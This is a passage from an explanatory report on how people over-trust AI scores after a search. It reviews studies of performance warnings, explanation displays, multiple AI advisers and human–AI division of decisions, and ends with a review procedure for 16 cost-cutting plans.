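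People may not use this information even when they have it. American fund advertisements that show past returns must carry a warning that "past performance does not guarantee future results". *Fooled by Success*, by Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, tested the warning on 167 people, who compared two funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, while the other's showed no pattern. On a nine-point scale, preference for the rising fund grew from 5.6 with 4 quarters to 7.0 with 11, and the warning made no difference.

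Of the participants who saw the warning, 81% later recognised it, and participants generally agreed with it. But they took it to mean that past performance is a helpful though uncertain guide. Their average agreement with that interpretation was 7.0 out of 9, compared with 4.3 for the idea that past performance is completely irrelevant. Someone who sees past performance as a helpful but uncertain guide can accept the warning and still choose the fund with the best record.

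Johnson and colleagues then wrote a stronger warning that, according to scientific research, funds "cannot perform any better than luck", so their past performance is irrelevant. In a study of 120 people, the stronger warning reduced the average likelihood of buying a fund from 6.6 to 5.7 out of 9. Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement made no difference, and neither did adding an officially proposed statement that future returns might be higher or lower.

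In another study, the stronger warning removed people's preference for a fund with a longer run of good returns. It also worked on university staff, most of whom had invested before. A different warning, that index funds do better than managed funds in the long run, was no more effective than the standard one, even though it also cited scientific research. To work, a warning apparently has to contradict the specific belief that leads people to chase past returns.

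These effects were modest, and the purchases were imaginary. When people divided an imaginary $1,000 between two funds, the amount they put into the one with the longer record fell from $604 to $541 with the stronger warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that the warning may work less well against longer records.

In *Resisting the Lure of Past Performance*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton tested warnings on 996 people whose pay depended on their choices between a cheap fund and an expensive one. The standard warning generally didn't help, and it led people with low financial literacy to choose the expensive fund more often. In the experiment with people who had never invested, a different message did help. It said that some people invest based on past performance and that "funds with low fees have the highest future results". This may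 have worked because it told people what to look for, not just to be careful.

A reviewer of plan 7 can't use the strong fund warning unchanged, because an AI's score has some relevance. A comparable message would be "On average, half of a top plan's lead is luck. Expect 112.5, not 125." This directly contradicts the mistaken belief and gives the reviewer a number to use, but none of these studies tested a message about partial discounting.

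Describing the search could make reviewers more confident. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton found that people can value a service more when they can see the effort that goes into it, such as a travel website's search for flights. A reviewer might take "best of 1,000 plans" as a sign of thoroughness and forget that a longer search also raises the winner's average overstatement. But mentioning the alternatives doesn't always backfire, since Koehler and Mercer's simple cue about the wider set of funds reduced people's error. It is probably safest to put the corrected estimate next to any description of the search.

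### Changing the display

Many AI systems show reasons for their recommendations. These reasons help a reviewer discount correctly only if they make bad recommendations look worse than good ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each. The share of correct decisions, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second.

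The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answers in this experiment and in one from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

| Task | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | The AI's verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Car prices | The verdict, separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% |
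| Science problems | The AI's answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Science problems | The answer and the AI's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Science problems | The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Science problems | The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the car experiment, people who saw more information agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their results because the AI was usually right. The separate verdicts increased acceptance only when they agreed with each other, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy.

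At the acceptance rates in the table, the fuller display would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 47% of the time. Approving the top-ranked of the 16 cost-cutting plans is right only about 38% of the time, because that plan usually saves less than the existing reform. If reviewers responded as the car buyers did, the fuller display would reduce their share of correct decisions from about 53% to 51%.

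Palod and colleagues gave people mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve, along with AI answers that were right half the time. Of the material added to these answers, only arguments for and against each one led people to accept more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, but with only 25 people in each condition, this could be due to chance. Still, asking an AI for the best case against plan 7 takes little effort, and the answer might show that the estimate depends on one unusually cheap month.

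#### More advisers and fewer recommendations

A reviewer could also ask several AI systems about the same plan. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. With three advisers instead of one, people's accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% when predicting incomes and from about 64% to 68% when predicting whether someone would want a second date. It did not clearly improve when predicting whether defendants would reoffend, and five advisers were no better than three on any task.

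People found the AI advisers' mistakes harder to resist when the advisers agreed. People who had the right answer kept it 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, when two of the three AIs gave the wrong one, but only 21% to 42% of the time when all three did. The AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. For plan 7, a second AI that uses different accounts would be more useful than four that use the same ones.

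Giving advice less often can also change how people respond to it. Wolczynski and colleagues measured this in the last two decisions of their financial experiment, when everyone received advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had given no advice on some earlier decisions, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% and 73.4% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice was always good, so the experts benefited from accepting more of it.

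### Dividing the decisions

An organisation can let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and leave the rest to people, instead of having it help people with every decision. Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in their experiment on true and false statements.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's score | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's score | 72.3% |
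| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its score | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its score | 74.9% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the AI's score on the uncertain ones added only 0.2 points. People were useful on the uncertain cases because they could look things up and the AI couldn't. They tended to put in less effort when the AI looked confident, so those were poor cases to give them.

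The best division of cases between people and the AI will depend on the AI. GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division would still leave some cases to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Their method relies on calibrated scores. If an organisation let an AI approve any plan with a high raw score, the most overstated plans would skip review. A safer rule for the cost-cutting plans would use corrected estimates and automate only rejections. If the AI rejected every plan with a corrected estimate below 110, the reviewer would have about 27% fewer plans to read, and the rejected plans would on average be worse than the existing reform.

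### A procedure for the 16 plans

These steps combine the remedies with the best support. No study has tested the whole procedure.

1. Before the search, record what comparable plans have saved, which here is 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and set aside some accounts for a later check. The Treasury's guidance also starts from similar past projects.
2. Have the AI shrink all 16 scores and then rank the plans. The arithmetic supports this if the errors are independent and bell-shaped, and so do Hu and Tang's experiments.
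3. Show the reviewer 112.5, with a label explaining that the figure is already corrected and the best argument against the plan. The label is untested, and the evidence for including the argument is the small study by Palod and colleagues.
4. Ask the reviewer to change the figure only for a specific fact that the AI didn't have, such as a lost contract. A similar instruction reduced people's errors in the demand-forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues.
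5. If there is no such fact, keep the existing reform, because 112.5 is less than 115. If a fresh evaluation would cost less than it is worth, run one and approve plan 7 only if the new score is above 120. That threshold assumes the new score has an independent error of 10. Hu and Tang's check on new questions supports the general approach.
6. Record what each approved plan saves and compare it with the final estimate. If approved plans fall short on average, the AI's scores are probably less reliable than the organisation assumed, or their errors aren't independent, and the next corrections should be larger.
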